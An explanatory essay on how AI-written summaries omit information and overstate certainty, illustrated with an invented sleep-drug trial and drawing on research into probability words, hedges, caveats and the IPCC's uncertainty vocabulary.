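# How AI systems should signal the lossiness and uncertainty of their summaries

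## What a summary loses and what its reader needs to know

A summary is commonly defined as a text that conveys the important information in the original and is much shorter (*Towards Personalized and Human-in-the-Loop Document Summarization*, 2021). People have long written summaries, such as abstracts, briefings, drug labels and news stories about scientific papers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many too. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) mention companies that are piloting AI summaries of cases for judges, in place of the ones paralegals write. They add that a summary may tempt its reader to read the original less carefully.

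Every summary leaves out information. Problems arise when readers cannot tell what is missing, or when the summary sounds more certain or more general than the original.

Take an invented example. A company tests a new sleep drug, and the trial report makes ten points:

1. 240 adults aged 18 to 40 took part.
2. The trial ran for 12 weeks.
3. The drug may shorten the time to fall asleep.
4. The average gain was 11 minutes.
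5. The 95% interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fits the data) was 2 to 20 minutes.
6. The trial included nobody over 65.
7. 14% of those on the drug left because of dizziness, against 3% of those on placebo, a dummy pill.
8. The drug's maker paid for the trial.
9. The authors call the result preliminary.
10. A larger trial is under way.

An AI system turns this into one sentence: "The drug helps people fall asleep 11 minutes faster over 12 weeks." A 70-year-old reader who sleeps badly sees only that sentence.

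### Loss and omission

The word "lossy" comes from data compression. A lossless method lets a computer rebuild the original file exactly, while a lossy one discards detail to save space. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies how short an encoding can be for a given amount of distortion. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) applies the theory to summaries. The rate is the length of the summary, and the distortion is the share of questions about the source that the summary cannot help to answer. If a reader had one question about each of the ten points, the sleep-drug summary would answer two of them: how long the trial ran and how large the gain was.

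Lossiness is the extent to which a summary omits or changes the content of its source. A count of questions is a crude measure of lossiness because it gives the length of the trial and the dizziness equal weight.

Graves, Ning and Basu (2019), in *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results*, include importance in the measure. They also point out that a compressed file goes to a decoder, a program that unpacks it, whereas a summary must be usable as it is. Their example is a weather report that lists high winds, a high UV index, heavy rain, low visibility and a typhoon. A summary can keep just the UV index and the typhoon, because readers can infer the wind, rain and poor visibility from the typhoon, but not the UV index.

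Their formula gives each fact W that the reader might need to learn a weight u for its importance. i(W) is the probability that someone who has read only the summary would assign to W. The summary's loss is the sum of u × (1 − i(W)) over all these facts. Suppose W is "this trial tested nobody near my age", with a weight of 1, and the 70-year-old would give it a 10% chance after reading the one-line summary. The loss on that item is 0.9. If the summary had kept the words "adults aged 18 to 40", the reader could have inferred point 6 from point 1, and the loss would have been zero.

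The model assumes the reader knows exactly how often each kind of report occurs, which no real reader does. It also doesn't specify the weights, and Graves and colleagues concede that any summary someone might call optimal, by whatever standard, is optimal under their model for some choice of weights. So nobody can call a summary good or bad without first deciding whose needs the weights reflect.

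The same goes for omission, which is best defined as leaving out something in the source that matters for the reader's purpose. The larger trial (point 10) matters much more to a doctor wondering whether to wait than to someone idly curious about sleep drugs. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, likewise defines omissions as content that "should have been included", which a human annotator has to judge.

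### Hedges and three kinds of doubt

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "suggests". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) starts from a 1973 work by the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that membership of a category is often a matter of degree and that hedges can make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. Some hedges, such as "likely" or "possible", are also verbal probabilities, which express a chance without a number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

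*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "certainty distortion" for cases where a rewritten text sounds more or less certain than its source. It defines the distortion as the certainty expressed in the new text minus the certainty expressed in the original, so changing "may shorten" to "helps" gives a positive difference. The paper rightly separates this from whether the claim is true. If the larger trial showed that the drug works, "the drug helps" would be true but would still misreport the original "may shorten".

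A reader of a summary can therefore be in doubt about quite different things.

*Is the source's claim true?* Source uncertainty is the doubt that a source's authors express about their own claims. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) divides such doubt into direct uncertainty, about a fact or number, and indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the underlying science. The interval of 2 to 20 minutes is an example of direct uncertainty, and the word "preliminary" is closer to the indirect kind. The maker's funding also gives a reader a reason for some doubt, though the source's authors express none about it. Losing this sort of information can have large consequences. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The official inquiry that followed, the Butler Review, found no deliberate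 distortion in the dossier, but it found that warnings about the limits of the intelligence, present in the original secret assessments, were missing or not clear enough in the public version.

Fidelity uncertainty is doubt about whether the summary reports the source correctly. For example, the report may have given 17 minutes where the AI system wrote 11. This doubt would remain even if the trial were flawless.

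A summary that leaves out something important can give the reader the wrong idea, even if every sentence in it is true and faithful to the source.

If the summary instead said "The drug *probably* helps people fall asleep 11 minutes faster," the reader couldn't tell whose doubt "probably" expressed. It could be that of the trial's authors or of earlier researchers they cite. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, built software to distinguish these two cases. The doubt could also be the AI system's, because it may have been unable to read a table properly. Or the word may reflect no doubt at all, since, as Ulmer and colleagues note, people also hedge to be polite, and a model trained on human writing may well have picked up the habit.

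The reader needs to know whether the trial's researchers were unsure of the result or the AI system was unsure it had read the report correctly. Checking the figure in the report resolves only the second doubt. The first is a reason to wait for better evidence.

The word "probably" can't signal an omission. A hedge weakens a claim that is on the page, and the summary contains no claim about dizziness.

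### What the sleep-drug summary loses

| What happened | Points | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of who took part | 1, 6 | No age range, and no sign that the trial excluded older people |
| Omission of a harm | 7 | No mention of dizziness |
| Omission of grounds for doubt | 5, 8, 9, 10 | No interval, funder, "preliminary" or pending trial |
| Certainty distortion | 3 | "May shorten" became "helps" |
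| Claim made broader | 1, 4 | An average among 240 younger adults became a fact about "people" |
| Carried over | 2, and the figure in 4 | 12 weeks, 11 minutes |

The summary reports both numbers correctly but misleads the 70-year-old, mostly through the word "people", which seems to include anyone who reads it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, call this kind of statement a generic, meaning that it describes a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". A generic leaves open how many members it covers ("children like sweets" could mean some, most or all of them). The tense also matters, because "the average gain was 11 minutes" describes one group of participants in the past, while "helps people" extends the result to everyone now.

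Peters and Chin-Yee found much the same thing in a real summary. A trial report had concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the word "safe".

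Readers fill gaps in a summary with what they already expect, and they may not notice doing it. Glassman once searched Google for the chance of fraternal twins by mother's age. The AI-generated answer listed rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women in several age brackets, all over 35. These seemed high, but they fitted the common belief that older mothers have more twins. The figures were accurate, but the cited page showed that they covered only women using assisted reproduction, where doctors often transfer several embryos at once. The answer left this out, along with the rate for women under 35, which was higher still. A searcher who trusted the answer would have believed that age explained the rates, and nothing in it gave a reason to look further.

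Age can affect how well a sleep drug works. In 2009 two Dartmouth physicians, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, compared American drug labels with the internal reviews of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves the labels. One of their cases was the insomnia drug Rozerem. International Business Times' *Key information missing from U.S. drug labels* gives the laboratory results that Rozerem's label omitted. On the drug, adults over 64 took 31 minutes to fall asleep and younger adults took 24, compared with 38 minutes on placebo. If the placebo figure holds for both groups, the drug helped older adults fall asleep 7 minutes sooner and younger adults 14 minutes sooner.

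Leaving out the dizziness may be worse. In the invented trial, dropouts due to dizziness rose from 3% to 14%, about one extra person for every nine who took the drug, and everyone who took it was 40 or younger. Real sleep drugs raise the same worry. *Adverse events of pharmacological interventions for insomnia disorder in adults*, which pools many trials, links seven drugs to a higher risk of dizziness than placebo, and *Brief Intervention as a Method to Reduce Z-Hypnotic Use by Older Adults* connects prolonged use of one common family of sleeping pills with falls. The latter also cites a meta-analysis in which 13 patients had to take the drugs for one to sleep better, but only six for one to have an adverse event. A summary that gives only the benefit omits the harm, which is more useful for a 70-year-old to know.

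### What a signal would have to do

A disclosure convention is a regular way of telling readers about a summary's omissions or uncertainty, in words, numbers, layout or links. Schwartz and Woloshin proposed one for drugs. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Prescription* (2009), a press release about their article, they wanted every FDA review to open with a standard summary that gave the main trial results in tables and highlighted the reviewers' uncertainties, which drug labels tended to omit. They had also designed a "drug facts box", a simple table of benefits and harms. In their 2006 test of the box, described in CBS News' *Key Drug Facts Often Left off FDA Labels*, 70% of patients who saw the boxes picked out the better heartburn drug, compared with 8% of those who saw drug advertisements. Advertisements are a weak comparison, but the test rightly measured what readers concluded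 rather than whether they liked the box.

Two standard measures apply to signals that express a degree of confidence: calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated or felt probabilities match how often claims turn out to be true. Of the summaries an AI system marks as 90% likely to be faithful, 90% should be. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. A signal can be calibrated without discriminating. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. A notice under every summary that AI can make mistakes likewise doesn't show which summaries are wrong.

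The same metrics apply to readers' confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures how closely people's confidence in a model's answers tracks the model's accuracy, and compares that with the model's own confidence. Omissions need a similar check. A good signal would make readers wary when a summary leaves out something that matters to them, but not otherwise. A warning on every summary couldn't distinguish the two cases.

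The 70-year-old should conclude that the trial offers no direct evidence about people of that age, that its result is tentative even for young people, and that dizziness is worth raising with a doctor. Which signals, added to that one sentence, would lead the reader to these conclusions, and how could we test whether they did?

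## How people interpret probability words and hedges

The sleep-drug report said that the drug "may" shorten the time to fall asleep and called the result preliminary. An AI summary that kept both words would have been more faithful, but it would have helped the 70-year-old only if that reader understood "may" roughly as the report's authors meant it. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such words since at least the 1960s, mostly by asking them to turn words such as "likely" into numbers. They have studied plain hedges such as "may" less, and much of what they know about those comes from experiments with science news.

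### Measuring what a word means

The simplest way to measure how people interpret a word like "likely" is to ask them for the single percentage it stands for. The answers are easy to average, but they don't show how vague the word is to each person. Someone who answers 75% might find 60% just as acceptable, or might think 60% is wrong.

Some researchers ask people for a range: the lowest and highest chance that a probability word could describe. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which the typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

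Describing a probability word by a range implies that every probability in the range fits the word equally well. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, instead represented a word's meaning with a curve called a membership function, which scores each probability from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the word. A score of 0 means the word doesn't cover that probability at all, and a score of 1 means the probability is a perfect example of it. To find the curve, the researchers showed people pairs of spinners, wheels of chance with a coloured sector, and asked which one the word described better, and by how much. In a quicker version, people rate how well the word fits each of several percentages.

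Take an invented reader who thinks that "likely" could mean anything between 50% and 95%, and that 80% is the best example. If the curve runs in straight lines between those points, it looks like this:

| Chance | 50% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "likely" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

The peak is at 80% and the spread is 45 points. The curve also has an average, which weights each probability p by its fit μ(p):

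W = ∫ p μ(p) dp ÷ ∫ μ(p) dp

For a triangle like this one, W is the mean of the three corners, (50 + 80 + 95) ÷ 3 = 75%. It is lower than the peak because the curve stretches further on the low side. So the same reader could honestly say that "likely" means 80% or 75%, and if a study asks for only one number, researchers can't tell whether the reader gave the peak or W.

The curve shows how well a word fits each probability. A score of 0.5 at 65% means that 65% is a middling example of "likely", much as a man of 180 cm is a middling example of "tall". The curve is not a probability distribution, so the score doesn't mean there is an even chance that the writer had 65% in mind. Curves also differ in shape from person to person. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, two-thirds of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak, but a quarter only fell from left to right, which means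 those people thought the word fitted better as the chance got lower.

Such membership functions seem to capture more than a willingness to fill in scales. In another experiment, people had to say quickly which of two chances was larger, with each chance given as a word or a number. A model that used their membership functions predicted their reaction times 70% better than the same model without them.

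### Steady averages and scattered readers

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to assign numbers to 41 words and phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but the probabilities for seemingly opposite phrases did not add up to 1. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79, and "quite unlikely" averaged 0.11. If a source says that a treatment is "quite unlikely to fail" and a summary changes this to "quite likely to succeed", the average reader's estimate of the chance of success falls from 89% to 79%.

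Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people. Adding "very" roughly halved the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" averages 70%, "very likely" should average about 85%. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were steady enough to serve as the basis of an official code.

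The more recent meta-analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* by Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), gives less reason for confidence. It pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and calculated averages for 35 expressions. The averages rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" through 50% for "perhaps" to 95% for "definite", which Vogel and colleagues call a common consensus. But for 29 of the 35 expressions, results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. The median study had 70 participants, the samples were mostly students, and only one study asked patients. The 7% average for "impossible" is also odd, since hardly anyone uses the word to mean a 7% chance, and Mosteller and Youtz had put it at 1%. Because nobody can answer below zero, a few strange answers are enough to raise the average.

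Individual readers can interpret a probability word very differently even when the average interpretation is stable. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989), individual interpretations of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%, according to Vogel and colleagues. The study measured the words in three ways and got consistent results, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain this variation. People also differ in the words they choose. In one experiment described in Wallsten and Budescu's review, 20 people used 111 phrases to describe 11 different chances in their own words.

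A single person's interpretation of a probability word is similarly vague. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022), a review of recent research, reports that an average person's range for "reasonable doubt" covers about 40 percentage points, and that some physicians' range for "possible" covers 63.

People agree more on the order of probability expressions than on the numbers they stand for. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions similarly but assigned them quite different numbers. A reader of a summary can therefore probably tell that a "very likely" benefit is more probable than a "likely" one, but can't tell what probability the writer had in mind.

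### Context and the pull towards 50%

People also interpret the same probability word differently depending on the subject. The US National Weather Service once allowed its forecasters to use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%. Wallsten and colleagues gave these forecasters the word in medical sentences. The forecasters read it as 39% on average when it described the likelihood that an ankle twisted at football was sprained rather than broken, and as 18% when it described the likelihood of life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Sprains are common and deadly reactions to vaccines are rare, and the forecasters let this background frequency, or base rate, influence how they read the word. If people who use an official definition at work don't apply it consistently elsewhere, ordinary readers of a fixed vocabulary are unlikely to do better. Experiments with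 the vocabulary used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, test this more directly.

People seem to read a probability word as a higher chance when the outcome is more severe. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that people expect doctors to soften bad news out of politeness, so they adjust the probability upward. But Wallsten and Budescu mention a study in which cancer patients interpreted the same phrases similarly whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death.

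Readers also tend to interpret other people's probability words as closer to 50% than intended, as people did with verbal forecasts in two experiments in Wallsten and Budescu's review. Dhami and Mandel describe a study of drug side effects in which people who saw only words overestimated low chances, such as 2 in 100, and underestimated high ones, such as 85 in 100, compared with people who saw both words and exact numbers. The scale may explain part of this effect, since an estimate of a 2% chance can be much further too high than too low. Whatever the cause, readers get the wrong impression, and "dizziness is very unlikely" may worry them more than the writer expects.

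Writers are badly placed to notice when readers misinterpret their probability words. According to Dhami and Mandel, people's judgments of whether they have communicated a probability successfully are unrelated to whether they have. If a writer uses "likely" to mean 85% and a reader takes it to mean 65%, nothing in the exchange reveals the difference to either of them. Similarly, a developer who finds the wording of an AI system's summaries clear can't tell from that whether readers will interpret it as intended.

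Most of the studies that ask people to put numbers on probability phrases give little or no context, so they probably understate how much readers disagree. In two of the studies that Wallsten and Budescu discuss, readers differed more about most phrases in a specific context than without one, presumably because they assumed different base rates.

Participants in these studies also usually have nothing at stake when they answer. Someone can write 15% beside "unlikely" and then, when deciding whether to take a real pill with an unlikely side effect, act as if the chance were zero. The studies therefore measure what people say a word means, and other experiments are needed to find out how they act on it.

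### Directionality

"There is a small chance that the drug will help" and "It is unlikely that the drug will help" could both describe a 15% chance, but most people would hear the first as mildly encouraging and the second as discouraging. The phrases differ in directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening or to it not happening.

Psychologists can detect whether a probability phrase is positive or negative by asking people to finish a sentence. People might finish "It is unlikely that the drug will help, because ..." with "the trial was so short", and "There is a small chance that the drug will help, because ..." with "it worked for some people". A phrase is negative if people give reasons why the event won't happen, and positive if they give reasons why it will. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun proposed that most probability phrases are either positive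 or negative, regardless of the numbers people attach to them. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003) followed up in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* by looking for signs of direction in the phrases' membership functions.

Whether a probability phrase is positive or negative can affect decisions more than the probability people think it conveys. Dhami and Mandel report that people were more likely to recommend a medical treatment when a positive phrase described its chance of working than when a negative one did, even though the same people thought the positive phrase best fit a lower probability. In another study, people took more precautions against a climate hazard when positive phrases described the risk, which also led to more false alarms.

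A phrase's directionality also affects the writer's credibility. Forecasters who called an event "unlikely" lost more credibility when it happened than forecasters who had given it a 20% chance. A phrase such as "a small chance" did less damage than "doubtful". Writers who want to protect their credibility whatever happens therefore have a motive unrelated to the evidence for choosing one phrase over another.

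A summary can change what readers think about without changing the probability they infer, which makes the change hard to catch. Suppose a report says there is "some chance" of dizziness and the summary says dizziness is "unlikely". If readers assign both phrases the same probability, the certainty distortion is about zero, even though the summary has shifted their attention from why dizziness might occur to why it probably won't.

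### Hedges in science news

A word like "may" is harder to study than "likely" because it doesn't indicate a particular range of probability. In science news, it usually weakens a causal claim, so researchers have studied how strongly readers think a sentence implies causation.

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments. In one, described in *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017), 71 people with an average age of 27 saw headlines about science, politics and sport and rated, from 0 to 100, how far one thing caused the other. Headlines such as "Being breast fed makes children behave better" scored 75 or more. Versions with "is linked to" and "is associated with" both scored around 50, whatever the reader's level of science education.

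In later experiments that added hedges, readers took "can make" as a fairly strong claim, just short of "makes". They took "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable, and as no stronger than "is associated with". Style guides for science writers rank these expressions much more finely, with "may cause" stronger than "might cause" and both different in kind from a statement of correlation, which is not a causal claim. Adams and colleagues conclude that readers have only three categories: direct cause, "can" cause, and everything weaker.

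This suggests which rewordings do harm. Changing "may shorten" to "might shorten" makes no difference to readers, but changing it to "can shorten" moves the claim up one category, which is easy to miss because "can" also looks like a hedge. The sleep-drug summary changed "may shorten" to "helps", which moved the claim from the weakest category to the strongest.

An earlier analysis found that 81% of news articles about correlational studies exaggerated the finding by the standards of the style guides. According to Fradera, the figure fell to about one in five when the researchers counted only changes that readers would have noticed. That is a fair defence of the journalists, but if people see moderate causation in "is associated with", even a careful headline leaves them believing something that the study didn't show.

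Telling readers how researchers got their result may make them less likely to mistake an association for a cause. Calvin Isch and colleagues tested this on 1,105 people using abstracts of social science papers, in work summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). The papers used cross-sectional data, which are collected at one point in time and can reveal an association but generally can't show what causes it. Readers often took abstracts with causal wording as evidence of cause. Replacing that wording with terms like "associated" reduced this tendency (β = −0.3, with a 95% interval of −0.43 to −0.07). So did adding a label that named the method (β = −0.4, interval −0.56 to −0.19). The intervals overlap too much to say which works better, but a label has the practical advantage in a summary of leaving the paper's wording unchanged.

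Writers can also add a caveat, a whole sentence about a study's limits, but they rarely do. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, cite a count in which only 14% of health press releases from 2011 carried a suitable caveat. They suspected that writers think caveats are confusing, boring or both, and set out to test whether they are.

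Participants read nine short science stories. Some had no caveat, some ended with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and others added a sentence explaining a particular weakness. Readers rated from 0 to 100 either how confident the researchers were or how interesting the story was. The general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and the more detailed one by about 19. Neither changed interest by more than half a point, and the statistics favoured "no effect" on interest over "some effect" by more than eight to one. In a follow-up with 99 new readers, caveats didn't make the stories feel harder to understand. In the last experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases to publish, and caveats made no difference to their choices.

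Caveats do not seem to drive readers away, at least from short news stories read by people who are paying attention (the researchers excluded answers from anyone who failed a memory question). It is less clear whether readers understood the caveats. Bott and colleagues also tested nonsense caveats. One story about testosterone and empathy ended with the "caveat" that the hormone also increased activity in a certain brain area, which is not a limitation. Perceived confidence still fell by about 6 points. The same fact presented as an exciting development had no such effect.

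Bott and colleagues welcome this result because it means that even a caveat too technical for most readers will convey caution. But such a caveat doesn't tell those readers what to be cautious about. Part of the effect comes from the word "caveat" or "limitation", which an AI system could attach to any summary, reliable or not. The ratings also measured how confident readers thought the scientists were, not how confident the readers were themselves, so a reader could notice the scientists' caution and still buy the drug.

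### Words or numbers

Wallsten and Budescu describe a survey of 442 students in which 65% preferred to express uncertainty to others in words and 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. About a third held both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to express it in numbers and receive it in words. Students who preferred words found them easier and more natural, while those who preferred numbers found them more precise.

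Dhami and Mandel think readers are right to prefer numbers when a decision matters. Most people use no more than ten or so probability terms, which is too few to separate a risk of 2% from one of 0.1%. People are also worse at combining probabilities expressed in words, and tend to guess instead of calculating. Exact numbers make forecasters accountable, because anyone can later check how often their 70% predictions came true, whereas people can disagree about what "likely" meant. Dhami and Mandel also reject the common worry that numbers disadvantage people who are bad at maths, because those people struggle with probability words too, and in one study exact numbers did not harm the least numerate.

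The main objection to using numbers is that a writer often has no exact number to give. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a figure such as 52% suggests precision the speaker may not have, which is a particular danger when a machine produces the figure. Teigen (2022) adds that treating words as an imperfect substitute for numbers is too narrow, because phrases also carry meanings that depend on the conversation. Dhami and Mandel accept some of this. Their review covers only uncertainty that someone could in principle express as a number, and they acknowledge that a range may be the best option when a problem has many uncertain parts. But some readers take the top of a range as the correct value. In one study, nearly half of the participants put off a decision after seeing a range, although waiting cost them money and they already had the best estimate.

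Researchers have also found it surprisingly hard to show that people make better decisions with numbers than with words. Wallsten and Budescu review several experiments in which people bid on or ranked gambles after learning the odds in words or numbers. In one, numbers raised winnings by 1.2% and cut losses by 4.7%, but the bids were nearly the same. In another, one person saw the odds and described them to a partner, who then bid, and the average results were identical for words and numbers.

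To explain how decisions can be about right on average when people differ so widely over words, Wallsten and Budescu suggest that someone who has to act on a vague word settles on a single value near the peak of its curve. For the invented reader above, that might be any value between 65% and 87.5%, where the fit is at least 0.5. One person picks too high and another too low, so their errors roughly cancel in the average, but individual decisions vary more. This variation matters little to an experimenter averaging hundreds of bids, but a patient deciding about one drug doesn't benefit from other people's errors in the opposite direction.

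In the gambling experiments, people also gave more weight to whichever quantity they knew more precisely. Participants ranked the gambles mainly by the chances when they saw the chances as numbers. When they saw the chances as words, they ranked the same gambles mainly by the prizes, which were always exact amounts. Suppose a summary says the drug works "11 minutes faster" but "may cause some dizziness", although the report gave exact figures for the dizziness too. If the finding carries over from gambles to medicines, readers will give more weight to the exact benefit than to the vague harm.

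Some writers leave out uncertainty because they fear losing readers' trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range therefore seems the safer way to show that a figure is uncertain, although some readers have trouble with ranges.

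When an AI system summarises a report, the report's contents partly settle the dispute. The system can copy the trial's 2-to-20-minute interval and dropout rates, and replacing them with words would discard information that readers say they want. But the trial report gives no probability for "may", so a summary that replaced the word with "a 70% chance" would be inventing the figure.

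## The IPCC's fixed vocabulary and how readers understand it

If readers disagree about what "likely" means, an institution can try to fix the meaning in advance with a standardised lexicon, a list of verbal probabilities with a numerical range for each. The best-known one belongs to the IPCC, whose authors assess thousands of papers and summarise what scientists know about the climate and how sure they are of it. Each IPCC report comes with a shorter Summary for Policymakers, which its 195 member governments approve line by line.

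IPCC authors have used written guidance on uncertainty since the Third Assessment Report in 2001. This is probably the longest public trial of a standardised vocabulary, and psychologists have tested how thousands of readers understand it.

### The likelihood scale

The current rules come from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which gives authors two scales. The likelihood scale expresses the probability of an event or result. It has seven standard terms and three extra terms (marked with an asterisk) for use where appropriate.

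| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the ranges extend to 0% or 100%, so they overlap. An outcome with a 97% chance is "extremely likely", "very likely", "likely" and "more likely than not" all at once. "Likely" means at least 66%, with no upper limit, which suits authors who know that a probability is at least that high but can't say how much higher. In ordinary conversation, though, if a friend says it will likely rain, you assume they aren't almost certain, because they would have said so. A reader who brings this habit to an IPCC report will take "likely" to exclude the top of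 its official range.

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors who know enough to give the full probability distribution, or a range such as 90–95%, instead of using the fixed vocabulary. They also warn that people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest reporting both.

### The confidence scale

Someone might say that a coin has about a 50% chance of landing heads because they have tossed it thousands of times, or that a new drug has a 50% chance of working because they know nothing about it. Under the IPCC's rules, authors may use "about as likely as not" for the coin, but not to express a lack of knowledge. They use a separate scale, confidence, to describe how well founded a finding is.

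To rate confidence, authors make two judgments. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these give a grid of nine boxes. Confidence rises towards the corner where robust evidence meets high agreement, and has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. There is no formula for getting from a box to a level, and two teams could give different levels to findings in the same box. In some boxes the authors may not be able to give a level at all:

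| Evidence and agreement | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a likelihood |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A confidence level or a likelihood if possible, otherwise the two ratings, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement" |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | Only the two ratings |

Mastrandrea and colleagues say that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance. It also differs from statistical confidence, the kind in a 95% confidence interval.

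The sleep-drug trial shows why that matters. Its 95% interval for the time saved, 2 to 20 minutes, reflects only chance variation among 240 people. It doesn't account for this being a single trial, paid for by the drug's maker, with a larger one under way. A careless writer might still call the drug "extremely likely" to work because the whole interval is above zero. An author following the IPCC's rules would probably rate the evidence as limited and have trouble rating agreement from one study. That author wouldn't normally use a likelihood term, because the rules call for high or very high confidence in the finding first.

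IPCC authors may give the likelihood alone when confidence is high or very high, so "likely" with no confidence level implies that confidence is at least high. If a summary shortens "likely (medium confidence)" to "likely", it creates a certainty distortion, because anyone who knows the rules will assume more confidence than the authors had. Dropping "likely" as well makes the distortion worse, because authors may state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

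### The rules for the Seventh Assessment Report

Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote their guidance for the IPCC's fifth report, refining notes by the IPCC (2005) for the fourth. The IPCC decided not to update it for the sixth, and it seems to be in force for the seventh too. *Background material*, a briefing by Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) for an IPCC workshop that February, still cites the 2010 guidance as the basis for confidence statements. No replacement seems to have appeared before experts began to review the first draft on the physical science of climate change, a review that the IPCC (2026) scheduled for 10 August to 2 October.

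In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose an updated framework for rating findings about whether climate policies have worked. They complain that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment that nobody else could retrace. They would tie the statements to systematic reviews, which gather and appraise the studies on a question by a published method. This would help writers rate findings more consistently, but it leaves open whether readers understand the ratings.

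### What readers make of the likelihood terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. One was that heatwaves and heavy rain were very likely to keep becoming more frequent. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant.

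One group saw only the sentences. A second could also click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third saw the official range beside the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

Readers who saw the terms without numbers gave them probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Their median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, just under the official minimum of 90%, and a quarter of them put it below 70%. Their median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Most also put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, even though people rank such words fairly consistently when they see them in a list.

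Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, which probably made them harder to understand. The researchers had reversed some of the IPCC's statements to get enough negative terms, and one of the resulting statements was that it was very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". Still, they found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term. Readers' views about climate change didn't consistently explain the spread in their answers either, so it wasn't just due to sceptics discounting the IPCC's statements.

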